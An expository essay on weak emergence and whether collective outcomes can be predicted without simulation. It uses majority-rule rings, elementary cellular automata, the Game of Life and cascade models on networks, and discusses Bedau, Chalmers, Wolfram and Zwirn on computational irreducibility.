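# Weak emergence and whether collective outcomes can be predicted without simulation

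## Rules for agents, outcomes for populations, and what counts as a prediction

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a pattern weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about a system's parts but can be derived from them only by simulation. Traffic jams are a common candidate, since they form when enough drivers each react to the car in front, though no driver intends a jam. Other candidates are shared conventions and cascades, in which one person's choice sets off the next person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* quotes the social scientist Joshua Epstein on this kind of emergence: "We get macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge."

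Someone who knows exactly how each individual behaves may be able to work out the collective result without simulating it, depending on what counts as a simulation and what they want to predict.

### Five people on a ring

A micro rule determines an agent's next action from what it observes. A macro outcome is a property of the whole population, such as the share of people who adopt a habit. An agent-based model is a computer model that applies a micro rule to every agent and records the macro outcome. Such models are most common in the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and they contain no global equation for how the individuals move. In one of the best known, Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, the agents are squares of two colours on a chessboard, and each has a threshold for how many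 similar neighbours it needs. Even low thresholds produced fully segregated boards.

A much smaller model can be worked out on paper. Five people sit in a ring, and each uses messaging app A or B. Every week, all five check their own app and their two neighbours' apps, then adopt whichever is most common among the three. Suppose they start with A, B, A, B, A.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Users of B |
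|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | A | B | A | 2 |
| Week 1 | A | A | B | A | A | 1 |
| Week 2 | A | A | A | A | A | 0 |
| Week 3 | A | A | A | A | A | 0 |

In the first week, persons 2 and 4 each sit between two users of A and switch to A. Person 3 sits between two users of B and switches to B, although the group as a whole is moving towards A. Persons 1 and 5 are neighbours in the ring, and each keeps the other on A. A week later person 3 switches back to A, and nothing changes after that.

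Now let the two users of B sit side by side, as in A, A, A, B, B. Everyone has a neighbour who agrees, so nobody ever switches and B keeps its two users. The micro rule and the starting share are the same as before, but the macro outcome differs. Knowing only that 40 per cent began with B is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

The final outcome can be worked out without simulating every week. Nakar and Ron (2022), in *The Structure of Configurations in One-Dimensional Majority Cellular Automata*, studied this rule on rings of any size. Two or more adjacent people who agree never change again. Everyone else belongs to a stretch where A and B alternate, and each week the person at each end of the stretch joins the settled group next to them. Each person therefore ends up with the choice of the nearest settled group. The exception is a ring with an even number of people who alternate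 perfectly, where everyone switches every week forever. This cannot happen on a ring of five, where the final number of B users must be 0, 2, 3 or 5.

How much work this saves depends on the starting arrangement. If 1,001 people alternate all the way round except for one adjacent pair on A, simulating the outcome takes 500 weeks of 1,001 decisions, about half a million in all. One pass round the ring is enough to see that the only settled group is on A, so everyone ends on A. This start is unusual, though. In simulations that Nakar and Ron cite, random starts on rings of 1,000 tended to settle in fewer than five steps, so the saving is usually small.

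### Cellular automata

The ring is also a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which one fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and its neighbours' states. The simplest interesting kind is a single row of cells with two states, 0 and 1, where each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of the cells on either side. Three cells with two states each can form eight neighbourhoods, from 111 down to 000. A rule assigns a new state to each neighbourhood, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who analysed them in *Statistical Mechanics of Cellular Automata* (1983), called these automata "elementary" and gave each rule a number from 0 to 255.

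The number is a compressed form of the rule table. This is Rule 110:

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 01101110, is the binary form of 110 (64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2). Writing the number in binary and placing its digits under the neighbourhoods recovers the rule. The majority rule from the ring has the bottom row 11101000, so it is Rule 232.

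Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, uses a shorter statement of Rule 110, in which a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. From a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, the next rows are 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. The pattern grows to the left, and its interior soon looks unlike anything one would guess from the table. By contrast, Wolfram points out in *More Cellular Automata* that under some other rules all the cells have the same colour after one step.

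The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life runs on a square grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive and otherwise dies, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Conway chose the rules to make the population's behaviour "both interesting and unpredictable" (Gardner, 1970, *The Game of Life, Part I*). One starting pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle into a repeating state.

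### Simulation and shortcuts

Scientists use the word "simulation" loosely. The narrowest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation is a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model by step-by-step methods. For questions about weak emergence and prediction, it is more useful to define simulation as computing the state of every agent at every step. A shortcut calculates a macro outcome with much less work than that, for instance because the amount of computation does not grow with the number of agents.

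*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) has an example that shows the difference well. One bacterium divides in two, its daughters divide, and so on, and none dies. How many bacteria are there after *n* generations?

- One program goes through the population and adds one new bacterium for each existing one. It performs 2ⁿ − 1 additions, which for 30 generations is more than a billion.
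- A second program keeps only the total and doubles it once per generation. For 30 generations it performs 30 doublings.
- A third computes 2ⁿ directly, without going through the generations in between. The number of operations grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

The program that adds bacteria one at a time is a simulation, and the direct formula is a shortcut. Doubling the total is the borderline case. It moves forward generation by generation, as a computer does when it solves an equation for the average behaviour of a population, and the encyclopedia's narrow definition of simulation would include it. It still counts as a shortcut because the work depends on the number of generations, not the number of bacteria. Any single equation that gives next week's share of users from this week's is a shortcut for the same reason, since solving it for a billion people takes no more computation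 than solving it for a thousand. Such an equation may still be inaccurate. The total is enough for bacteria because they all behave alike, but the share of B users was not enough on the ring of five. Running an agent-based model a thousand times and averaging the results is not a shortcut, however simple the resulting curve looks.

Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if nobody can get its result faster than by going through its steps, but "its result" can mean several things.

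### Four targets for one post

Suppose someone puts a post on a social network. Each person who shares it gives each of their contacts one chance to share it at the next step, with probability β, and then has no further influence. Epidemiologists call this the Reed-Frost model. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié) analysed it for computer viruses and worms, and *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) used essentially the same model for posts on Twitter. One might want to know at least four things.

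| Prediction target | Question about the post |
|---|---|
| Exact trajectory | Who shares it, and at which step? |
| Distribution of outcomes | How likely is each final number of sharers? |
| Regime or tipping point | Does it fizzle out or reach a sizeable part of the network, and at what value of β does that change? |
| Bound | What number of sharers will it not exceed, at least on average? |

Whether the spread of the post is predictable may have a different answer in each row.

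The exact trajectory of a post cannot be predicted, even with simulation, because each act of sharing depends on chance and a simulation produces one possible history rather than the one that will happen. Even if we knew beforehand which links would carry the post, we would have to trace them person by person from the first sharer to find everyone who would eventually share it. Most forecasters do not try to predict the exact trajectory. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) distinguishes micro-level prediction, of what individual users do, from macro-level prediction, of how much attention an item gets, and most of the methods it covers are macro-level.

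The tipping point is easy to calculate when everyone is in contact with everyone else. Let *c* be the average number of people whom the first sharer persuades, which is β times the number of contacts. Draief and colleagues recover the classical result that below *c* = 1 the post reaches a handful of people, however large the network, while above *c* = 1 it can reach a fixed fraction γ of everyone, where γ solves γ + e^(−γc) = 1. For *c* = 1.5, γ ≈ 0.58, which can be worked out on a pocket calculator whether the network has a thousand people or a billion.

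In this network the same equation comes close to giving the distribution too, because γ is also the probability that the post takes off. With *c* = 1.5 there is a 58 per cent chance that about 58 per cent of people share the post, and a 42 per cent chance that hardly anyone does. The average is about 34 per cent of the population, so a forecast that gave only the average would be wrong about nearly every post.

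Cascades on real networks are harder to predict, and the best evidence of how much harder comes from Martin and colleagues. They tried to predict how many retweets a link posted on Twitter would get, using only information available before anyone had shared it. They had 852 million tweets and unusually detailed data on users and content. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. To find out how much of the remaining variation was due to chance, they simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. When all posts were equally infectious, and the forecaster knew how infectious they were and who had started each cascade, R² reached at most about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15 per cent from post to post, that limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for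 every post.

Martin and colleagues acknowledge that these ceilings come from a simplified network and a measure that is sensitive to a few enormous cascades. Still, the forecaster in the artificial network already knew everything that could be known before the post went out. The remaining error came from the spread of outcomes within the distribution, so a forecast of the distribution could have been exactly right while the forecasts for single posts were often far off. Forecasting the distribution took a lot of computation, as the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for every combination of starting user and infectiousness.

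Calculating a bound takes less information than calculating a distribution, and sometimes very little. Suppose everyone has exactly ten contacts and β is 5 per cent. There are 10ᵗ chains of contacts of length *t* starting from the first sharer, and the post travels the whole of each one with probability at most 0.05ᵗ. The expected number of sharers is therefore at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. This bound holds for any number of people, and calculating it doesn't require knowing who is in contact with whom.

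When people have different numbers of contacts, Draief and colleagues replace the ten with λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix (a table of ones and zeros showing who is linked to whom). λ₁ is never larger than the best-connected person's number of contacts. If βλ₁ is below 1 and one person starts sharing in a network of *n* people, the expected number of sharers is at most √n / (1 − βλ₁). For a million people and βλ₁ = 0.5, this upper bound is 2,000, or 0.2 per cent of the network. The actual figure may be far smaller. In a star, where one hub is linked to everybody else and the others are linked only to the hub, a post that starts at the hub reaches about 500 people on average under the same conditions, and one that starts anywhere else reaches between one and two.

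The converse of the bound does not hold in general in the one-chance model, so βλ₁ = 1 is not always a network's tipping point. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) comes close to saying that it is when it states that the epidemic threshold depends only on the largest eigenvalue, "not on local details". On a ring, λ₁ is 2, so β = 0.9 is well above the supposed threshold. But a post on a ring can only travel left and right, and in each direction it stops at the first person who ignores it. It reaches 19 people on average, whether the ring has a thousand members or a billion, and there is no tipping point at any β below 1. At the other extreme, a few accounts have enormous numbers of links. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) reports that in power-law networks with an exponent of 3 or less, the threshold vanishes and an epidemic is possible at any transmission rate.

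It also matters when a forecast is made. Predicting a cascade's final size from a short initial portion is nearly hopeless because almost all cascades stay small. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) instead took cascades that had already reached a given size and predicted how much further each would grow, with strong results. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking". It is useful to a marketer who can still change the campaign, but it can't guide someone who has yet to write the post.

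Even when the target and date are fixed, a prediction can be more or less successful. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). If two forecasters are each right about the weather on six days out of ten, the one who claims 60 per cent confidence every day scores 0.48, and the one who claims 90 per cent scores 0.66.

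## Weak and strong emergence

Everything that happens on the ring of five follows from the micro rule and the starting arrangement. Philosophers who believe in strong emergence hold that some properties of a whole system do not follow from the facts about its parts, even for someone who knows all those facts and can calculate without limit. Weak emergence, the idea relevant to traffic jams and cascades, is more modest. Bedau developed it partly in reaction to strong emergence.

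### Strong emergence

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a group of British philosophers asked whether physics could explain life, mind and chemical bonding (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One of them, Samuel Alexander, thought life was a new quality with its own laws, which investigators had to accept with "natural piety" because nothing explained it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* credits C. D. Broad with the most developed version of the view. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knows the microscopic structure of matter and can do any calculation. Broad thought the archangel could work out the structure of ammonia but not how it smells.

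Broad's chemical examples no longer hold up well. He doubted that anyone could deduce a compound's properties from those of its elements, but within two years of his book physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain the bond in a hydrogen molecule. The smell of a compound is a harder case because it concerns experience.

In *Strong and Weak Emergence*, David Chalmers (2006) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a low-level domain but truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths in that domain. His one clear candidate is consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Chalmers thinks that experience depends on the brain through laws additional to those of physics.

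Timothy O'Connor's stronger definition of emergence, which Bedau takes as his target, requires an emergent property to directly influence the system's parts in a way that does not reduce to what the parts do to one another. Philosophers call this irreducible downward causation. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, grants that it is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic", since by definition the new power cannot come from adding up the powers of the parts. He also sees no use for it in science. Its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were by then about 25 years old. Bedau accepts ordinary downward causation, such as a traffic jam slowing each car in it, because the jam's effect on any one car is the effect of the other cars.

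A defender of strong emergence can reply that every science ends in laws that nothing deeper explains. A further law that applied only to matter in certain arrangements would be no more magical than the law of gravity. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, describe a possible law of this kind. The change in each particle would depend on its own state, on the particles it interacts with, and on a third term that is zero unless the whole system is in a special state, such as atoms arranged in the form of a brain. Experiments on a few particles at a time would never detect the third term. Carroll and Parola consider this a logical possibility, though everything physicists know about quantum field theory is evidence against it. They would also describe such a law as a correction to an incomplete micro theory.

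Bedau later conceded that strong emergence would deserve acceptance if the evidence were good enough. His better objection is therefore that the evidence is missing, and he seems to be right. This objection largely doesn't affect Chalmers's case, because his definition concerns what people can deduce and does not require experience to move particles.

Chalmers uses the term "weak emergence" differently from Bedau. In *Varieties of Emergence*, he applies it to truths that are unexpected given the low-level principles. He notes that strongly emergent phenomena will probably be weakly emergent too, whereas nothing can be both on Bedau's definition.

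### Bedau's definition

Bedau considers a system S whose parts change according to a micro rule, which he calls the microdynamic D. A macrostate P is a property of the whole system that consists entirely in the states of its parts. In 1997 he called P weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". Simulation, in his sense, means applying D repeatedly to see whether P appears.

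In a closed, deterministic system, the only external condition is the starting state. In an open system, the external conditions also include whatever enters or leaves. If the rule involves chance, they include the result of every chance event. For the post on the social network, the final number of sharers follows from a complete list of which contacts would respond to which sharers. The number is therefore derivable in Bedau's sense, although no forecaster could have the list in advance. Bedau accepts that such outcomes are predictable only "in principle".

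Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, restated the definition: P is weakly emergent if and only if it is "derivable from all of S's micro facts but only by simulation". The micro facts are the rule, the state and location of every part, and any outside influences or chance events. He also spelled out two background conditions:

- The parts and their interactions must settle everything else about the system.
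- P must be a kind of property that the parts cannot have themselves. One person cannot have a 40 per cent share of B users, for instance.

Bedau calls any property that meets the second condition "nominally emergent". This very broad category includes being a circle, since individual points have no shape. But anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can tell immediately that they form a circle, so this property is not weakly emergent.

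Bedau's main example is the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life that takes 1,103 steps to settle. Some patterns grow forever, such as "glider guns", which regularly emit gliders, groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid. The R pentomino also emits gliders, and its debris keeps colliding and changing, but it eventually stops growing, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau classes this limit on its growth as weakly emergent because, as far as anyone knew when he was writing, the only way to find out whether the pattern would stop growing was to run it.

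Other patterns can be predicted without simulation. A two-by-two block never changes, since each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. A lone glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after four million steps it will be a million cells further along the diagonal.

Bedau also looks at two variants of the game. In 3-3 Life, a cell needs exactly three live neighbours to come alive or stay alive, and random starts quickly collapse into a few small patterns that stay still or blink. In 2-2 Life, it needs exactly two, and a chaotic mass of cells almost always spreads across the grid. Anyone who has watched a few runs of each variant can predict its outcome. Bedau still calls both outcomes weakly emergent, because people make these predictions from experience of earlier runs, not by deriving them from the rule. A weakly emergent outcome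 can therefore be easy to predict once someone has run the simulations.

### Is weak emergence only in the mind?

Needing a simulation sounds like a human limitation. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, considers three reasons for thinking that it is one. Perhaps only irreducible downward causation would make emergence real. Perhaps people call things emergent when they have not yet found a simpler explanation. Or perhaps "complex" only ever means complex for humans. His reply draws on the two earlier papers, and the argument across all three runs roughly as follows:

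1. The definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If a new Newton discovers a shortcut tomorrow, people will change their minds about what is weakly emergent, but the facts will stay the same.
2. Whether a shorter derivation exists is a formal question, like whether a theorem has a proof. The answer does not depend on who is asking.
3. A faster mind would not help. A "Laplacian supercalculator", working many orders of magnitude faster than any human, might learn the R pentomino's fate in an instant, but only by going through the same steps.
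4. Those steps mirror what happens in the system. Each cell changes because of its neighbours, and a simulation follows these causes one by one. Bedau calls this "crawling the causal web".
5. So if every derivation has to go through the steps, the reason lies in how the causes are connected and not in the person doing the deriving.

The argument is convincing, but it doesn't help anyone recognise a case of weak emergence. Bedau admitted in 1997 that he knew of no proof that the R pentomino's growth can be derived only by simulation, though he thought the claim had plenty of empirical support. That seems fair, but it means that most claims of weak emergence are conjectures about derivations nobody has found.

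The philosopher Jessica Wilson thinks that Bedau's notion is about knowledge, even if it is objective. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) defines emergence as material dependence on the parts combined with "ontological and causal autonomy". The whole must be distinct from its parts and have effects of its own. In earlier work, she argued that Bedau's definition does not guarantee this autonomy. A pattern that people can derive only by simulation may still be nothing more than the cells.

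In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Nora Berenstain replies that some limits on knowledge come from the world. Cantor proved that nobody can pair off the natural numbers with the real numbers, and mathematicians do not blame this on their own lack of ability. She borrows a similar example from the philosopher Alan Baker. An irrational number is usually defined as one that cannot be expressed as a ratio of two integers, and nobody thinks this makes irrationality a matter of human skill. Berenstain argues that when a limit holds for every possible observer, a feature of the world probably explains it.

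This is a good answer to anyone who thinks weak emergence is a form of ignorance, but Wilson was asking whether the pattern is anything more than its parts, and Bedau says it isn't. He comes closest to giving the pattern autonomy when he distinguishes accidental patterns from robust ones. A messy arrangement of cells may happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders, and so may a glider gun, but the gun would have made more if something had destroyed those six. Similarly, a transit strike jams the roads whichever drivers are on them, so the strike explains the jam better than a list of every car's movements does. Baker finds the contrast with the messy arrangement nearly circular, because Bedau lets the details vary only as long as the gun remains a gun. This dispute matters little to someone who wants to predict an outcome. They need to know whether a shortcut exists, and Wilson can accept that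 this is an objective question.

### What counts as "only by simulation"

Baker's main worry is that the phrase "only by simulation" is hard to make precise, and the R pentomino shows why. The grid is infinite, so people skip the empty regions, where they know nothing can happen. Running 1,103 steps also does not show that the growth has ended for good. To show that, someone has to notice that the remaining patterns stay still or repeat, and reason from this about all future steps. Bedau's standard example of derivation by simulation therefore depends partly on ordinary reasoning. Bedau can answer that the simulation is still necessary, even if it is not sufficient.

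Baker also constructs a derivation with no simulation in it. The starting pattern is an R pentomino, and R pentominoes stop growing, so this pattern stops growing. The argument is valid, so Bedau needs a reason to exclude it. He could require independent grounds for believing the premises, but simulations usually start from simplifications known to be false. Or he could require that the derivation also work for other starting patterns, but a proof can be about a single case.

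Whether a calculation counts as a simulation also depends on the choice of parts and time steps. The parts may be investors in a model of a market, or neurons in a model of one investor. Defining simulation as computing the state of every agent at every step settles many borderline cases, but only after the modeller has decided what the agents and steps are. Baker concludes that the central cases are clear but that a principled boundary is surprisingly difficult to draw.

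One way to avoid drawing a boundary is to treat weak emergence as a spectrum, as Bedau did in 2002. At one end are outcomes that people could derive without simulation in principle but have to simulate in practice. At the other are outcomes that would require an infeasible or infinite simulation. Paul Hovda turned this into a measure, which Bedau calls the most precise he knows. On this measure, a fact is more emergent the more simulation it takes to derive. The R pentomino's final state would presumably score high, and the permanence of a block would score zero. The majority ring of 1,001 people would score low, because one pass round the ring gives the answer. One difficulty is that the score may depend on the formal system used for the derivation.

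Philosophers usually define emergence by asking which properties of a whole are irreducible to those of its parts. In *Emergence Made Ontological?*, Huneman (2008) argues that this makes far too many properties emergent, because on one well-known set of criteria, mass is almost the only property whose value for the whole is the sum of its values for the parts. He instead calls a process emergent if there is no quicker way to get its result than to run it. Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible. Bedau also equates this irreducibility with weak emergence, though Tabatabaei Ghomi denies that a computationally irreducible process must be weakly emergent.

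When an even number of people in the majority ring alternate perfectly, knowing whether the week is odd or even is enough to tell who uses which app. The process is therefore not emergent in Huneman's sense. Huneman gives a similar example with a row of blinking cells, and compares it with an agent-based model of local norms that ends in the same kind of blinking pattern. He counts the process in that model as emergent, even though the two patterns look identical.

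Bedau's definition also includes disordered outcomes. The exact arrangement of the chaotic mass in 2-2 Life may well be derivable only by simulation, but few people would call it an emergent pattern. Huneman suggests excluding such cases with automatic filters that search for regular regions and the boundaries between them. Berenstain adds the condition that P must be algorithmically compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell's state. This probably excludes less than she hopes, because any disordered arrangement that grows from a small starting pattern can be described briefly by giving the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps.

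### Two recent alternatives

Carroll and Parola are interested in whether the macro level has laws of its own. They take a micro theory, a macro theory and a map Φ that assigns a macro state to each micro state. Let *E*(micro) be the rule that moves a micro state *a* forward in time, and *E*(macro) the corresponding rule for macro states. The macro theory emerges from the micro theory if

Φ(*E*(micro)[*a*]) = *E*(macro)[Φ(*a*)],

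at least approximately and within some range of conditions. In words, it makes no difference whether one runs the micro rule and then summarises the result, or summarises first and then runs the macro rule.

The dividing bacteria meet this condition if the macro state is their total number, because doubling the total gives the same answer as letting each bacterium divide and then counting. The ring of five does not meet it if the macro state is the number of B users, because two rings that both start with two B users can have different numbers of them a week later.

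Carroll and Parola then classify cases by the kind of map involved.

| Type of emergence | How the macro state relates to the micro state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The micro theory need not divide into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each macro object consists of particular micro parts, and a short formula gives its state | The motion of a planet's centre of mass |
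| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, but there is no short formula | Gliders in the Game of Life |
| 2, nonlocal | Macro objects or their interactions depend on scattered parts | A treaty in international relations |
| 3, augmented | The macro theory contains something that the micro theory lacks | Strong emergence, roughly |

The Earth's orbit is emergent on this account because astronomers can predict it from the positions and momenta of the centres of mass of the Sun and planets, while ignoring nearly everything about the particles inside them. Bedau counts this as a shortcut, so the orbit is not weakly emergent in his sense. The same is true of the number of bacteria. Conversely, the R pentomino's fate can be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense even if no macro theory predicts it.

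A 2026 definition of emergence depends on the observer, which Bedau tried to avoid. It uses "epiplexity", a measure introduced by Marc Finzi and colleagues of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. For example, two observers of the Game of Life, one with far more computing power than the other, both need only the rule to predict the next step. To predict many steps ahead, the stronger observer can keep applying the rule, but the weaker one lacks the computing power to do so and has to learn about blocks, gliders and what happens when they collide. Roughly speaking, a system is emergent if the two observers need about the same amount of structure to predict one step but increasingly different amounts for longer forecasts.

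This nearly reverses the role of shortcuts. For Bedau, a lone glider's position is not weakly emergent, because the glider moves diagonally at a steady rate and its position can be predicted without simulation. On the epiplexity definition, such regularities count towards emergence, because they are part of the extra structure that the weaker observer has to learn.

### What finding a shortcut shows

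On Bedau's definition, deriving an outcome without simulation shows that it was never weakly emergent, however surprising it was at first. This can happen even to one of his own examples, endless growth in 2-2 Life, which he treats as something that people know only from running the game. A cell in 2-2 Life is alive at the next step if exactly two of its eight neighbours are alive now, and otherwise it is dead. Suppose the top row of a starting pattern contains only two live cells, side by side. In the empty row above, the two cells directly over them have two live neighbours each and come alive. The cells to the left and right of those have only one live neighbour each and stay dead. The new top row therefore also contains only two live cells, side by side, and the same thing happens at every later step, so the pattern grows forever.

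The pattern climbs one row per step forever, whatever the rest of it looks like. So for these starting configurations, endless spread was not weakly emergent, even when nobody knew how to predict it without running the game. The exact arrangement of the cells further down may still be weakly emergent.

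## Computational irreducibility, chaos and chance

A few lines of reasoning were enough to predict endless growth in 2-2 Life. Wolfram doubts that such shortcuts exist for most systems that look complicated. A system can also be unpredictable when the calculation is easy, either because nobody can measure its starting state precisely enough or because the outcome depends on chance, and a faster computer helps little in either case.

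### Wolfram's claim

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram describes most of the great successes of theoretical science as ways of reducing computation. For example, the formula for an idealised planet's orbit gives its position on any date without tracing the motion up to that date. He thinks many common systems allow no such reduction. He calls these systems irreducible, and writes that predicting one takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

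He derives this from a conjecture he calls the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that there is a highest level of computational sophistication and that almost all processes that are not obviously simple reach it. If he is right, scientists and their computers are no more sophisticated than most of the systems they study, so they cannot expect to predict a system's behavior faster than the system produces it.

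His argument starts from universal systems, which can carry out any computation when given a suitable starting state. If a predictor always reached a universal system's result before the system did, the system could imitate the predictor, which would then have to be faster than itself. A rigorous proof must also account for the extra time that imitation takes. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) did this in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They showed that no program can speed up a universal machine on all inputs by more than a factor that grows very slowly, like the square of a logarithm.

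This result concerns predictors that work for every starting state, but many individual states are easy to predict. Rule 110 is universal, yet if it starts with a row of 0s, it produces 0s forever. Tabatabaei Ghomi makes the same point about natural processes. Even if no single algorithm predicts everything, many algorithms could each predict a broad range of cases.

Wolfram's broader claim that irreducibility is common rests on his principle of computational equivalence, but researchers have proved universality for only a few cellular automata. Wolfram (1985) wrote in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that reducibility "may well be the exception rather than the rule", though he conceded that some questions about irreducible systems may have simpler answers.

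The physicist Didier Sornette gives those simpler questions much more weight. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he calls Wolfram's message misleading because predictability depends on the level of description. The paths of the air molecules in a room are extremely complicated, but the ideal gas law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature in one equation. This is a good reply to the claim that irreducibility makes everything about a system unpredictable. But Sornette goes too far when he adds that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables, because the gas law does not predict where a particular molecule will be.

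### A formal definition

The dividing bacteria are a clear case of reducibility, because a program can calculate 2ⁿ directly by fast exponentiation. For 30 generations, it starts with 2 and squares repeatedly to get 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, the totals after 2, 4, 8 and 16 generations. Since 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30, multiplying the four totals together gives the answer, 1,073,741,824. This takes seven multiplications, and the program never calculates the total for the 29th generation.

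Fast exponentiation saves work and also skips intermediate states. Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition of irreducibility that excludes both. Let Eₙ be the state of an automaton after *n* steps. Their definition then has three parts:

1. A simulation is a program that, given any *n*, produces E₁, E₂ and so on in order until it reaches Eₙ. It is efficient if no other simulation beats it by more than a constant factor.
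2. A program is an "approximation" of a simulation if it produces intermediate results r₁, r₂ and so on, from which a single conversion program can recover E₁, E₂ and so on. Each conversion must take much less time than an average step of the efficient simulation.
3. The automaton is irreducible if every program that computes Eₙ for all *n* is an approximation of a simulation.

The second part is needed because a program can follow the automaton's steps without reproducing its states exactly. A program could compute every row with the colours swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would never produce the automaton's own intermediate states, but it would not be a shortcut, because it would still compute every row.

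Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no program can compute the result of an irreducible automaton faster than an efficient simulation by more than a constant factor. Because the automaton is irreducible, any fast program for Eₙ must produce the intermediate results r₁, r₂ and so on. Running the conversion on each of these turns the program into a simulation. The conversions add hardly any time, so the original program cannot be much faster than an efficient simulation.

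The 2011 definition was slightly too strict. After *n* steps from a single black cell, a row can be 2*n* + 1 cells long, and writing it out takes about as long as an average step of the simulation, so even the photographic negative would fail the test. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) relaxed the limit so that a conversion may take about as long as an average step. He also distinguished "strongly" irreducible functions, for which the intermediate steps must be computed for every *n*, from those for which this holds only for infinitely many *n*.

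A program that was always a thousand times faster than the best simulation would be very useful to a forecaster, but it would not count against irreducibility, because the definition ignores constant factors. The definition also concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes a program for the bacteria whose work grows only in proportion to *n*. It does so much work per generation, however, that adding the bacteria one by one is faster until about the tenth generation. A proof of irreducibility might therefore have little bearing on a forecast for the next ten weeks.

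Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any particular process meets their definition. Their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110, 2ⁿ written in base 10 and the *n*th prime number. The last two are doubtful, because fast exponentiation skips most of the earlier powers of 2, and mathematicians can count the primes below a given number without finding them all. Zwirn later pointed out that a program for 3ⁿ can also skip most of the earlier powers. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still describes the irreducibility of Rule 110 as unproved.

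### Rule 90

Without proofs, irreducibility cannot be judged reliably by how complicated a pattern looks, as Rule 90 shows. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. From a random starting row, it produces rows that also look random. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses it to illustrate the third of Wolfram's four classes of automata, whose behaviour looks random. In 1985 Wolfram expected most automata in that class to be irreducible.

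Rule 90 is not. Taking the new state from the two neighbours in this way amounts to adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 2. Each number in Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two above it, so a single black cell grows into Pascal's triangle with 1 for every odd number and 0 for every even one. After *n* steps, the cells at positions −*n*, −*n* + 2, and so on up to *n* are the binomial coefficients C(*n*, 0), C(*n*, 1), …, C(*n*, *n*) modulo 2, and the cells between them are 0. This is the row after five steps:

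| Position | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial coefficient | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| State of the cell | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the 0s in between, the row is 10100000101. Simulation gives the same result: 1, 101, 10001, 1010101, 100000001, 10100000101.

C(*n*, *k*) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of *k* lines up with a 1 in the binary form of *n*, so there is no need to calculate the coefficients. Finding the state of one cell after a million steps takes one comparison of two numbers with at most 20 binary digits each. Simulating the whole pattern takes about *n*² cell updates, or a trillion in this case.

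The same method works for any starting row, because each 1 produces its own triangle and the triangles add up modulo 2. It is especially quick when the number of steps is a power of 2, since every coefficient except the first and last is then even. After 1,024 steps, a cell's value depends only on the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right, and it is 1 if exactly one of them was 1.

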